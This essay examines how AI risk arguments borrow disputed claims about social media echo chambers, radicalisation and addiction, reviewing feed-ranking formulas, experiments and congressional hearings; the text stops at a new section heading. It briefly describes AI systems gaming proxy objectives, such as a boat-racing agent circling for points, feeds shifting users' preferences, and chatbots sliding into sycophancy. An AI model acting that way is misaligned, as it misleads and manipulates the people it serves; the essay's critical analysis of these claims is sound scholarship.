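# How AI risk arguments inherit contested social science claims about online harms

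## What do the three claims say, and what would count as evidence?

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite social media as a case where fairly simple AI has already harmed society. They rely mostly on three claims: that social media confines people to views like their own, that its algorithms push them towards extremism, and that it is addictive. Social scientists dispute all three, and the state of the evidence differs for each.

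Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave one of the best-known arguments of this kind in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wrote that social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximise the chance that a user clicks on an item. Russell argued that an algorithm gets more clicks if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it only shows people what they already like, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. The consequences Russell listed include "the resurgence of fascism" and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. Russell ended the passage by inviting readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

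Only that last step is about advanced AI. The earlier steps are about clicks, voters and recent political history, and a reader can doubt all of them and still accept the warning. In the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff took roughly this position, granting that a sophisticated enough system would change its users' preferences and asking for evidence that present systems do.

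### How a feed gets its order

A recommendation algorithm, also called a feed algorithm when it orders a feed, is software that selects and orders what a user sees. When a user opens the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from accounts the user doesn't follow but match the user's past interests. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in 15 ways, including liking, replying and reposting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and ranks the posts by their totals. It also applies some adjustments and filters.

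The weights are a choice by the company, and they matter a good deal. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give three of those in X's 2023 formula:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a joke, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. For a provocative political post, the figures are 2%, 0.5% and 1%. Counting only these three actions, the joke scores 0.097 and the political post 0.150, so the political post ranks higher even though the user is far less likely to like it. In August 2026 X published new weights that put a reply at 5.0. If only the reply weight changes, the joke scores 0.080 and the political post 0.065, so the joke ranks higher.

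The industry calls these reactions engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Companies would presumably rather maximise revenue or lasting satisfaction, but they cannot trace either back to the placement of a single post, whereas they can measure engagement immediately for every item. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and describes engagement as a proxy for the higher goals. A proxy objective is a measurable target that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. Optimising a proxy can lead to results that nobody wanted. Until 2012, for example, YouTube optimised for the rate at which people clicked on videos. Clickbait thumbnails spread, and the company switched to expected watch time.

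The company records what the user does next and trains later versions of the model on that record, so the model learns from behaviour that earlier recommendations helped to produce. This loop makes Russell's story conceivable but also hard to test, because the user's tastes and the algorithm's output keep shaping each other.

Two facts in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay make recommendation algorithms look less like master manipulators. Engineers program very little psychology into them, and they mostly look for patterns in how similar users reacted to similar posts. Their predictions are also poor for any one person, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Narayanan thinks the algorithms' power, and sometimes their danger, lies in the aggregate.

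### The claims, link by link

An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet mostly views like their own, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced by algorithmic personalisation. A socialist who chooses to follow only other socialists has built an echo chamber without an algorithm. To establish the echo-chamber claim in its worrying form, a researcher would have to show that a person's feed is one-sided, that what the person reads, watches and hears elsewhere does not make up for it, and that the narrowness changes beliefs or feelings. Blaming the algorithm also requires showing that the feed would have been more varied without it.

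Algorithmic radicalisation means that a person moves towards extreme views because of what an algorithm recommended. Here the chain runs from what the platform recommends to what the person watches, then to a change in attitude, and then to behaviour, such as a vote, a donation or an act of violence. Russell's passage adds a further step, from the behaviour of individuals to the fate of institutions. Attitudes can change in two ways, either of which can happen without the other. People can become more extreme about policy, or they can come to dislike the opposing political side more, which political scientists call affective polarisation.

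The third claim is about addiction. In clinical use, behavioural addiction means loss of control, craving, withdrawal and continued use despite harm, without a drug. Problematic use is a broader term for use that interferes with a person's life, whether or not it meets the criteria for addiction. The claim's causal chain starts with a design that makes people use a platform more, leads to a loss of control over that use, and ends in damage to health, sleep or work. Hours of use are evidence about the first step but don't establish loss of control, since a person may spend a long evening on an app and not miss it the next day.

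Russell's mechanism involves a preference shift, which is a change that a system causes in what its user wants. This is easy to confuse with the user discovering something new. If YouTube shows a woman her first video on woodworking and she watches thirty more, her clicks have become more predictable, but she may always have had a taste for it. Freitas-Groff raised this objection to treating changed clicks as changed preferences.

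Evidence for one link does not establish the next. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and let people choose among real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants saw four recommendations. For some people, three of the four shared the slant of the video they had just watched; for others, the split was even. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals who got slanted ones chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher, and conservatives chose a share 12 points lower. Political attitudes hardly changed. On an index from 0 to 1, most differences were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. A researcher who had recorded only viewing might have called the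 effect radicalisation.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Liu and colleagues started some moderates on a conservative video and others on a liberal one, then gave them slanted recommendations. Those who started on the conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than the others. This shows that the videos could persuade, but not that YouTube would have recommended them to those people.

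### What each kind of study can show

In an audit with automated accounts, researchers write programs that pose as users, give each a fixed routine and record what the platform recommends. Since the researchers control the behaviour, they can attribute differences in the recommendations to the platform. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts on YouTube and argued that the algorithm directed right-wing users to extreme content. But a program has no opinions to change, and its clicks may not resemble a person's. These audits also show how a system behaves but not why. Bekavac and Mayer therefore read X's published code instead, but found 13 points where running code depends on something X left out, including the values it actually uses for its ranking weights.

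Browsing records come from volunteers who let researchers log the pages they visit. They capture real choices and show where a visitor came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in such data that people often reach YouTube videos through links on other sites, and Chen and colleagues found that viewers of extremist channels tend to subscribe to them already. Both findings, which Liu and colleagues review, count against the claim that the algorithm leads people with no prior interest to extremist content. They do not settle the matter, because a recommendation may have first introduced the subscribers to those channels.

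Researchers need surveys to measure opinions, hostility and craving, because logs of online activity don't reliably show them. But surveys are weak evidence of cause. If teenagers who report more scrolling also report more unhappiness, the scrolling may have made them unhappy, unhappiness may have made them scroll, or trouble at home may have caused both. Repeating the survey helps establish which came first, but it doesn't rule out trouble at home as the cause of both. People also misremember how much time they spend online.

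A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers changed. It is the best tool for establishing cause and effect, but its result holds for the change the researchers made, on that platform and at that time. Assigning people a video to watch isolates its persuasive effect but removes the choice they would normally have. Comparing individuals also misses effects that reach everyone. Suppose politicians learn that insults spread further on an engagement-ranked feed, and become ruder. Participants in both groups then live with the ruder politics, so the difference between the groups does not reveal it. Liu and colleagues concede that their design holds the supply of videos largely fixed, as nearly all research on YouTube does.

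### How big is an effect, and what does a null result rule out?

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 19.6% of those who stayed on it considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. The paper reports the difference as 5.5 percentage points. It could also accurately be described as a rise of more than a quarter, which sounds much bigger. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

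When answers lie on a scale, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing by it makes a five-question index comparable with a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift takes the person in the middle to about the 55th percentile. The figure for views on the Trump investigations was 0.08, but it comes from a broader measure with statistical adjustments, so it cannot be converted into the 5.5 points. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the experimenters, called effects of this size small by the usual conventions and added that they had emerged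 after just seven weeks.

The same experiment shows how a null result, an effect researchers cannot distinguish from zero, can mislead. People who moved the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, showed no detectable change in their views. A study of that switch alone would have suggested that the algorithm has no political effect. The likely explanation is that users had started following conservative activists while on the algorithmic feed and kept following them after the switch. Another possibility is that the 24% who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may be different sorts of people from those who had not.

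A null result can also mislead when effects are slow to appear. Participants on the imitation YouTube watched for 23 minutes on average, while real users watch for years. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. That may be right, but a short duration cannot explain every null result. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users, and within ten days feelings towards the other party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. They designed the reranking themselves, though, and it targeted partisan hostility more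 directly than switching between X's own feeds does.

Rare effects are even harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that YouTube's recommendations radicalise one user in 10,000. The four experiments by Liu and colleagues had 8,883 participants in total, so we would expect fewer than one of them to be radicalised. At the same rate, 210,000 of YouTube's 2.1 billion monthly users would be.

A null result can still be informative. Three of the four experiments were large enough to reliably detect an average shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 attitude index, so they count against the idea that recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. Someone who then argues that the harm is slow or rare is making a different claim, and should say what evidence would count against it.

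### What a claim is for

How much evidence an AI risk argument needs for a claim about social media depends on how it uses the claim. Sometimes the claim is an illustration. To explain proxy objectives, for example, a writer can describe a feed that maximises clicks and ends up with clickbait. An invented example would work nearly as well. If the facts turn out to be wrong, the writer should find another example, but the reasoning would still hold.

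A claim can also serve as evidence that a mechanism operates. An author might argue that systems trained on human reactions learn to change the humans, and cite feeds as an observed case. Another might predict that chatbots trained on users' approval will drift into sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, because feeds trained on clicks drifted in a similar way. When a claim is used like this, it matters whether it is true, and the evidence has to concern the specific causal link in the argument. Evidence for Russell's mechanism would have to show that the algorithm's optimisation shifted users' preferences. Proof that the far right gained votes while social media spread would not show that.

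The remaining use is as a precedent for regulation, on the argument that governments acted too late on social media and so should act early on AI. This argument requires that the harm was real, that platform design was a cause of it, and that there is some reason to think rules would have helped. It does not require that the algorithm manipulated users. The evidence needed also depends on the rule. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, and lists the design of recommendation systems as a factor, as Bekavac and Mayer describe. A plausible harm is enough to justify requiring a company to assess it, but a ban on ranking by engagement would need much stronger evidence.

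These uses matter most when someone builds a threat model, an explicit step-by-step account of how a harm would happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A claim about social media may be a decisive premise in the model, meaning that removing it would change the conclusion or the recommended action, or it may be only an illustration. Russell's passage can be read either way. A critic who disproves the sentence about fascism removes a frightening example, but still has to find out whether software that maximises clicks changes what people want.

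## How did claims about social media enter arguments about AI?

When Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, newspaper readers had already come across most of the story it tells about social media. Writers on the internet had developed it over the previous eight years, and few of them were thinking about superintelligent machines.

### From the filter bubble to the rabbit hole

Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, popularised the term "filter bubble" in his 2011 book of that name. He explained it to The Marginalian (2011) as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". In WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, he gave the example of two people he knew who searched Google for "BP" during the BP oil spill. One got news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got stock tips. The presenter introduced his thesis as the internet "forcing us into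 echo chambers", already using the two terms interchangeably.

The searches show that Google gave two people different results, but not that either person missed the rest of the story, which was widely reported at the time, or that anyone's politics changed. The larger claim, in the extract from *The Filter Bubble* that appears in *Who Built America?*, was that democracy "depends on the citizen's ability to engage with multiple viewpoints". The extract's modest remedy is for companies to make it clear when they are personalising and to let people adjust the filters.

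By 2018 the worry had moved from narrowness to extremism. In the New York Times article *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Zeynep Tufekci (2018) wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for her work, YouTube began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account to watch videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube began to recommend left-wing conspiracy theories. She found the same pattern outside politics, where vegetarian videos led to vegan ones and jogging videos led to ones about ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century" and blamed the combination of AI and Google's business model.

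Tufekci had some evidence besides her own viewing. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, had written a program to track the site's recommendations, and with his help the Wall Street Journal had found that YouTube recommended extreme videos to people who watched fairly mainstream ones. Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, had searched for "crisis actor" and followed the recommendations to a network of about 9,000 conspiracy videos. This evidence covered only what YouTube recommended. Tufekci described the effect on viewers by analogy, comparing YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food while its customers' tastes adjust. She was making a claim about preference shift a year before Russell's book.

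Tufekci asked whether her suspicion was correct and answered that "good data is hard to come by" because Google was reluctant to share it. The next day, David Z. Morris covered her article for Fortune in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (2018). He called her exercise unscientific, though the headline stated its conclusion as fact. The Social Science Research Council's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* credits Tufekci with first stating the theory and describes "a constant drumbeat" of media coverage about it.

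*The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that Netflix released in 2020, combined all three claims. Its central figure is Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against business models built on capturing attention. Former employees of the platforms explain how they designed features to hold people's attention, and actors play out the story of a teenager whose feed draws him towards an extremist movement. The former employees are good witnesses to what the companies wanted and measured, but much weaker ones to the effects on the public, and the acted story is not evidence. The film reached a large audience, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later put at 100 million people in 190 countries, according to a transcript in The Singju Post.

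### How alignment researchers took up the example

The claims reached AI safety circles before the film came out. In May 2019, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon wrote a forum post titled *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The post described recommender systems as "extremely addictive" and listed side effects including "harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity, and political radicalization".

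Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, followed the four links given as support for this claim. Two led to news articles, which Shah ignores on principle. One led to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. Shah thought it had no connection to damaged relationships and, if anything, described people using Facebook to maintain them. The last led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why recommender systems should be blamed when email could just as easily be the cause. Another commenter noticed that the post linked to a New York Times article on radicalisation and pointed to a new paper disputing the newspaper's claims. At least some claims about social media therefore reached AI safety through links to news articles.

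Vendrov accepted the criticism. In October 2021, an update to the post called the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative" and added that the main argument did not strongly depend on it.

Vendrov and Nixon mainly wanted people to work on recommender systems because the work would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Recommender systems have billions of users, so researchers could use them to test methods for learning what people value. On a rough scale that Vendrov said he had very little confidence in, the benefit to AGI work scored 23 to 26 points and the direct benefit to users scored 20 to 23. The AGI argument depends on recommender systems being imperfectly aligned with their users, but not on their having radicalised anyone.

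The direct benefit depends much more on the harm being real. Vendrov and Nixon started from 2.4 billion hours of use a day, or 100 million years of use every year. They assumed that better-aligned systems would improve that time by 1%, which gave an annual loss equivalent to a million years of healthy life. They thought the 1% was conservative, but it is a guess, and the result is proportional to it.

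Shah doubted that even the post's main argument could work without the claim that recommender systems cause harm. If these systems have no clear problem, Shah argued, nobody can tell whether a given change will help or hurt. In that case, people who care mainly about AGI should do whatever helps most with AGI, which Shah expected to be something other than work on recommender systems. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender similarly could not tell what progress would look like without a way to measure whether a recommender is aligned with its users.

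Interest in the subject continued all the same. In 2020, Harris gave an interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists. The host asked listeners to research the alignment of recommender systems, and one responded with the forum post *Looking for collaborators after last 80k podcast*. Vendrov and Nixon went on to co-write a technical paper on changes to real recommender systems, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov et al., 2021). Their co-authors included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a researcher at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded.

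Russell meanwhile kept returning to the example. The passage in *Human Compatible* offers radicalisation as evidence that a mechanism is already at work, and supports this by reasoning about what an algorithm would gain from predictable users. In December 2021 he gave the first of his four Reith Lectures, a prestigious BBC series that no computer scientist had delivered before, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). According to the Church Times' *Radio review* (2021), machines that pursue an objective regardless of the consequences are not imminent, but social media already offers a glimpse of them. The pursuit of clicks has produced what the reviewer calls a "structurally antagonistic" way of communicating. In the review's account, the lecture used social media to illustrate a badly chosen objective.

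Russell set out his evidence more fully in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). Asked whether algorithms are destroying society, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the social media companies hold the facts. But he then said that the algorithms "have learned to manipulate people", at least according to "the mathematical models that we've built". In his account, each nudge is small, but hundreds a day can move someone a long way. A mathematical model can show what an algorithm would learn to do if it could plan ahead and its users were malleable enough, but not that YouTube or Facebook met those conditions.

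In the same interview, Russell used social media as a precedent for regulation. He recalled that governments once let anyone sell medicines, that hundreds of thousands of people were killed or injured, and that regulators took about a century to build a system of control. Algorithms, he said, have likewise had "a free pass for far too long". The missing data weaken his claim about manipulation but help his case for regulation, since his demands included letting researchers and governments see what the platforms were doing.

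### What the technical papers need from it

In papers with a formal argument, the social media example can often be removed without affecting the argument. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when it does harm to optimise an objective that leaves out some of what people care about. They introduce the problem with King Midas and then with recommender systems, which they call "perhaps the clearest demonstration". They write that engagement metrics fail to capture values such as truthfulness and time well spent, and that this "contributes to the prevalence of clickbait, misinformation, addiction, and polarization online". They give one citation for this claim.

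In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Their worked example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The person's utility, U, is the sum of the four, and the limit applies to the sum of their squares:

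U = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B. Suppose the feed starts with the best possible balance, with 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system will end up with about 7.1 each of A and B and none of C or D. Its score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the person's utility falls from 20 to about 14.1. In the version Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran, the feed starts out in chronological or random order. Because revenue and engagement quality start low, utility first rises, then levels off and drops.

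The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed but incomplete objective will eventually make the person worse off, without limit. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing attributes to extremes eventually harms the person more than it helps, and that the neglected attributes can fall far enough. The proof does not depend on any fact about Facebook, and a hospital or a school could replace the feed in the worked example. If it turned out that feeds had never polarised anyone, readers of the introduction would lose only the assurance that the harm in the theorem has already happened on a large scale.

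Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made that assurance more explicit in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They present social media as an observed case of "proxy gaming", in which an AI achieves its measurable goal without achieving the one its designers intended. They cite two sources for the claim that systems trying to maximise time on YouTube or Facebook often select "enraging, exaggerated, and addictive content". They then write, without a citation, that people "sometimes develop extreme or conspiratorial beliefs" after repeatedly seeing certain recommendations. The second claim is harder to establish because it concerns how recommendations affect what people believe, not only what the platform shows them.

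Hendrycks and colleagues have other examples that would be enough to show that proxy gaming happens. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same three targets for points without ever finishing the race. In another case, software used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software flagged fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have. Neither case, however, involves a system that changes people's beliefs, so neither could replace the social media example as evidence that AI can gain influence in that way.

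*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers a slower danger, in which people lose influence over their societies as AI takes over more of the work. It cites *Machine Culture* and *The Relevance of Algorithms*, which are about how algorithms help determine what a culture produces and notices. An argument of this kind needs evidence that software can redirect attention and taste on a large scale. Radicalisation would be one example, but so would less dramatic effects, such as a ranking system changing which songs become popular.

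Social media feeds were still a standard example in 2026. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) defines functional misalignment as a "structural mismatch" between the targets that algorithms pursue and what people want, need or value. It describes engagement-driven systems as amplifying whatever triggers anger, fear, envy and tribal feeling. Because the paper is about feeds, new evidence about them could weaken its argument much more than it could weaken Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

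### Harris, Hinton and Altman

Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin turned this history into a slogan in a talk in March 2023. Social media was humanity's "First Contact" moment with AI, "and humanity lost", according to the summary in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The second contact is with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Harris and Raskin listed the effects of the first contact, including addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy. They named no studies as they listed these effects. They said nobody had intended them, since the engineers were only trying to maximise engagement.

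They used social media mainly as a precedent. They argued that it had become hard to regulate because it was entangled with journalism, elections and teenagers' friendships, and they wanted to deal with language models before the same thing happened again. This argument about timing would hold even if social media had caused far fewer harms. If a teenager has to be on Snapchat because everyone else is, and a newspaper has to be on Twitter, then rules become harder to introduce each year, even if no feed has ever radicalised anyone. The slogan that humanity lost is harder to defend if social media turns out to have brought large benefits along with some moderate harms.

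The talk drew criticism for overclaiming, but according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, it has had 3.6 million views and informed briefings to US governors. In a later podcast interview (transcript in The Singju Post), Harris described the AI behind social media as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". "Misaligned" is defensible if it means that the software served users badly, but "went rogue" is much harder to defend, because the companies chose what their algorithms should maximise and could change it, as YouTube did when it switched from clicks to watch time.

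In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that AI "has already created divisive echo-chambers by offering people content that makes them indignant". BetaKit published the full text in *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits” in Nobel Prize acceptance*. Hinton gave no evidence for the claim, as is usual in a banquet speech. He also attributed echo chambers to content that makes people indignant, but people can become indignant by reading opponents at their worst, which is different from rarely encountering them.

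Hinton listed echo chambers first among short-term risks, followed by surveillance, cyberattacks, new viruses and autonomous weapons. He then turned to what he called a longer-term existential threat, from digital beings more intelligent than people. That part of the speech doesn't mention echo chambers. He said that "we now have evidence" that companies motivated by short-term profits will not put safety first, but he didn't say what the evidence was. Listeners may well have thought of social media. If he meant that, he needed a claim about how companies behave when profit and safety conflict. He could support that claim with a company's internal documents even if its feed had created no echo chambers.

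In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used social media feeds to explain what alignment means. The first step in his plan is to make sure that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and he called feeds "an example of misaligned AI". He wrote that feeds understand people's short-term preferences but keep them scrolling "by exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". This is close to the claim that social media is addictive, though he didn't use that word, and he cited nothing to support it.

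Altman's passage works as an illustration if readers recognise the experience of scrolling for longer than they meant to, and many will. Those who objected thought it illustrated the wrong thing. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, replied that his main fear was being unable to align a superintelligence with any goal at all, and that Altman's example gave the wrong impression. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, thought the description was fine, since aligning AI with long-term goals is one case of aligning it with any goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, which collects these replies, called feeds a helpful example but pointed out that they are clearly aligned with the companies that run them. In his view, everyone knows how to make feeds serve users better and why the companies don't do it.

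Lifland and Mowshowitz have the stronger argument. A feed that wastes its users' time while making money for its owner is evidence of a conflict of interest between the company and its users, which better incentives or regulation might fix. A superintelligence that nobody can control, including the company that built it, is a different problem, and evidence about social media use doesn't bear on it directly.

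### The lesson Congress drew

Politicians have used social media mainly as a precedent. When Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened the hearing by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to do better on AI. That summer, at a hearing where Russell was one of the three witnesses, Blumenthal said, "We can't repeat the mistakes that we made on social media ..." His office published the remark in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

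He went on to describe proposals for AI: licences for companies doing high-risk development, third-party testing, limits on some uses in elections and nuclear warfare, and more transparency. One bill, though, came directly from the social media debate. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had introduced it to deny AI the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

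Blumenthal's remarks make two claims, that social media did harm and that legislators acted too late, and a person can hold either without the other. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, Congress was not negligent in failing to prevent it. And Congress may have been too slow even if feeds never radicalised or addicted anyone, because a senator can make that case on children's privacy, fraud or the companies' secrecy. Tufekci complained in 2018 that Google would not share its data, and Russell was still complaining about the companies' secrecy in 2022. If a law had opened those records to researchers ten years earlier, people would now know much more about whether the three claims are true, so today's uncertainty is partly a result of the delay.

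If Pariser's and Tufekci's fears were exaggerated, waiting to legislate spared the country some bad laws. Congress would probably have regulated personalised search results if it had acted at once on Pariser's evidence, and it might have restricted YouTube's recommendations in response to Tufekci's without knowing whether they changed anyone's views. Anyone who says that legislators were too late should therefore be able to name a rule they ought to have passed and say what it would have prevented.

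The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media* describes a later hearing on children's screen time, where both claims came up again. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress had "failed to act on social media" over the past decade and could not make the same mistake with AI. She was defending states' right to pass their own AI laws. The Senate had protected that right in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

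Several witnesses said that AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, were a greater threat to children's emotional development than social media. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, acknowledged that researchers had studied AI less than social media because AI is so new. Speaking "as a parent and as a researcher", she worried about children having their first relationships with chatbots that flatter them. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, argued that children have an innate drive to attach to other people and that AI companions exploit it. These are hypotheses about attachment, and a study of Instagram can do little to confirm or refute them. Listeners had only the witnesses' judgement to support the comparison with social media.

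Radesky also described a Michigan bill that would restrict companion chatbots for children, partly by limiting how far companies can optimise them for engagement. That limit relies more on claims from the social media debate than a warning about delay does. It rests on the assumption that optimising for engagement caused the trouble with feeds and will cause the same trouble with chatbots, so its supporters need evidence for that causal link.

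In 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote. It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide, self-harm or violence. In his speech, Blumenthal cited social media as a precedent. "We've learned a lesson we can't rely on social media to regulate itself," he said, and he did not expect AI companies to be any different (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*).

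Blumenthal's main evidence was about chatbots. He cited parents' testimony to the Senate about what chatbots had done to their children, including one parent who asked when Congress would stop young people from dying. Such testimony can't show how common the harm is, but it concerns the product that the bill would regulate. Blumenthal would have a case for acting even without the comparison to social media. The comparison matters more to his choice of criminal penalties over voluntary promises, and to support that choice he needs to show that social media platforms broke their promises. Supporters of such bills can now also point to the 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube.

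### The texts compared

The evidence entries cover only the support each author or speaker offered for the claim about social media, not support for the wider argument.

| Text | Claim about social media or the internet | Use made of it | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pariser, *The Filter Bubble*, 2011 | Personalisation isolates people | Criticism of internet companies, not an AI risk argument | Examples such as two searches for "BP" |
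| Tufekci, 2018 | YouTube radicalises viewers | Criticism of YouTube and its business model | Her own viewing, Chaslot's program, journalism, Albright's search |
| Vendrov and Nixon, 2019 | Recommender systems are addictive and radicalise people | Evidence of misalignment, later played down | Two news articles and two papers, neither of which Shah thought supported the claims |
| Russell, *Human Compatible*, 2019 | Algorithms make users more extreme and so more predictable | Evidence that a mechanism operates; also an illustration | Reasoning about incentives |
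| *The Social Dilemma*, 2020 | All three | Criticism of the platforms | Mostly interviews, with an acted story |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021 | Engagement metrics contribute to addiction and polarisation | Illustration of a theorem; evidence that the harm is already real | One citation |
| Russell, interview with the World Economic Forum, 2022 | Algorithms have learned to manipulate people | All three uses | Mathematical models; he says the platforms' data are inaccessible |
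| Harris and Raskin, *The AI Dilemma*, 2023 | All three, and the breakdown of democracy | Precedent for acting early | No studies named for the list of harms |
| Blumenthal, Senate hearings, 2023 | Congress ignored the danger for too long | Precedent for regulation | None in the remarks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Feeds select addictive content, and some users become extreme | Evidence that proxy gaming already happens | Two citations for the content, none for the change in beliefs |
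| Hinton, Nobel banquet speech, 2024 | AI has created divisive echo chambers | Example of a short-term risk | None |
| Altman, 2025 | Feeds override long-term preferences | Illustration of misalignment | None |
| Senate Commerce Committee hearing | Social media harmed children, and Congress failed to act | Precedent for regulation | Expert testimony; Twenge says there is less research on AI |
| Blumenthal on the GUARD Act, 2026 | Social media companies can't regulate themselves | Precedent for criminal penalties | None for social media; parents' accounts of harm from chatbots |
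| *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, 2026 | Feeds amplify outrage and reduce diversity | Evidence for the mechanism, and the paper's main subject | Citations on feedback loops and diversity |

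## Do social media users live in echo chambers?

Pariser warned about personalisation in 2011, and in 2024 Hinton told a Nobel audience, as if it were settled, that AI had created echo chambers. Researchers looked for echo chambers in the years between, and their answers range from about 5% of online news readers being in one to political scientist Kevin Munger's claim in *Unbundling and Abundance* that "social media is an echo chamber". Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

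### Whom people share with, and what they read

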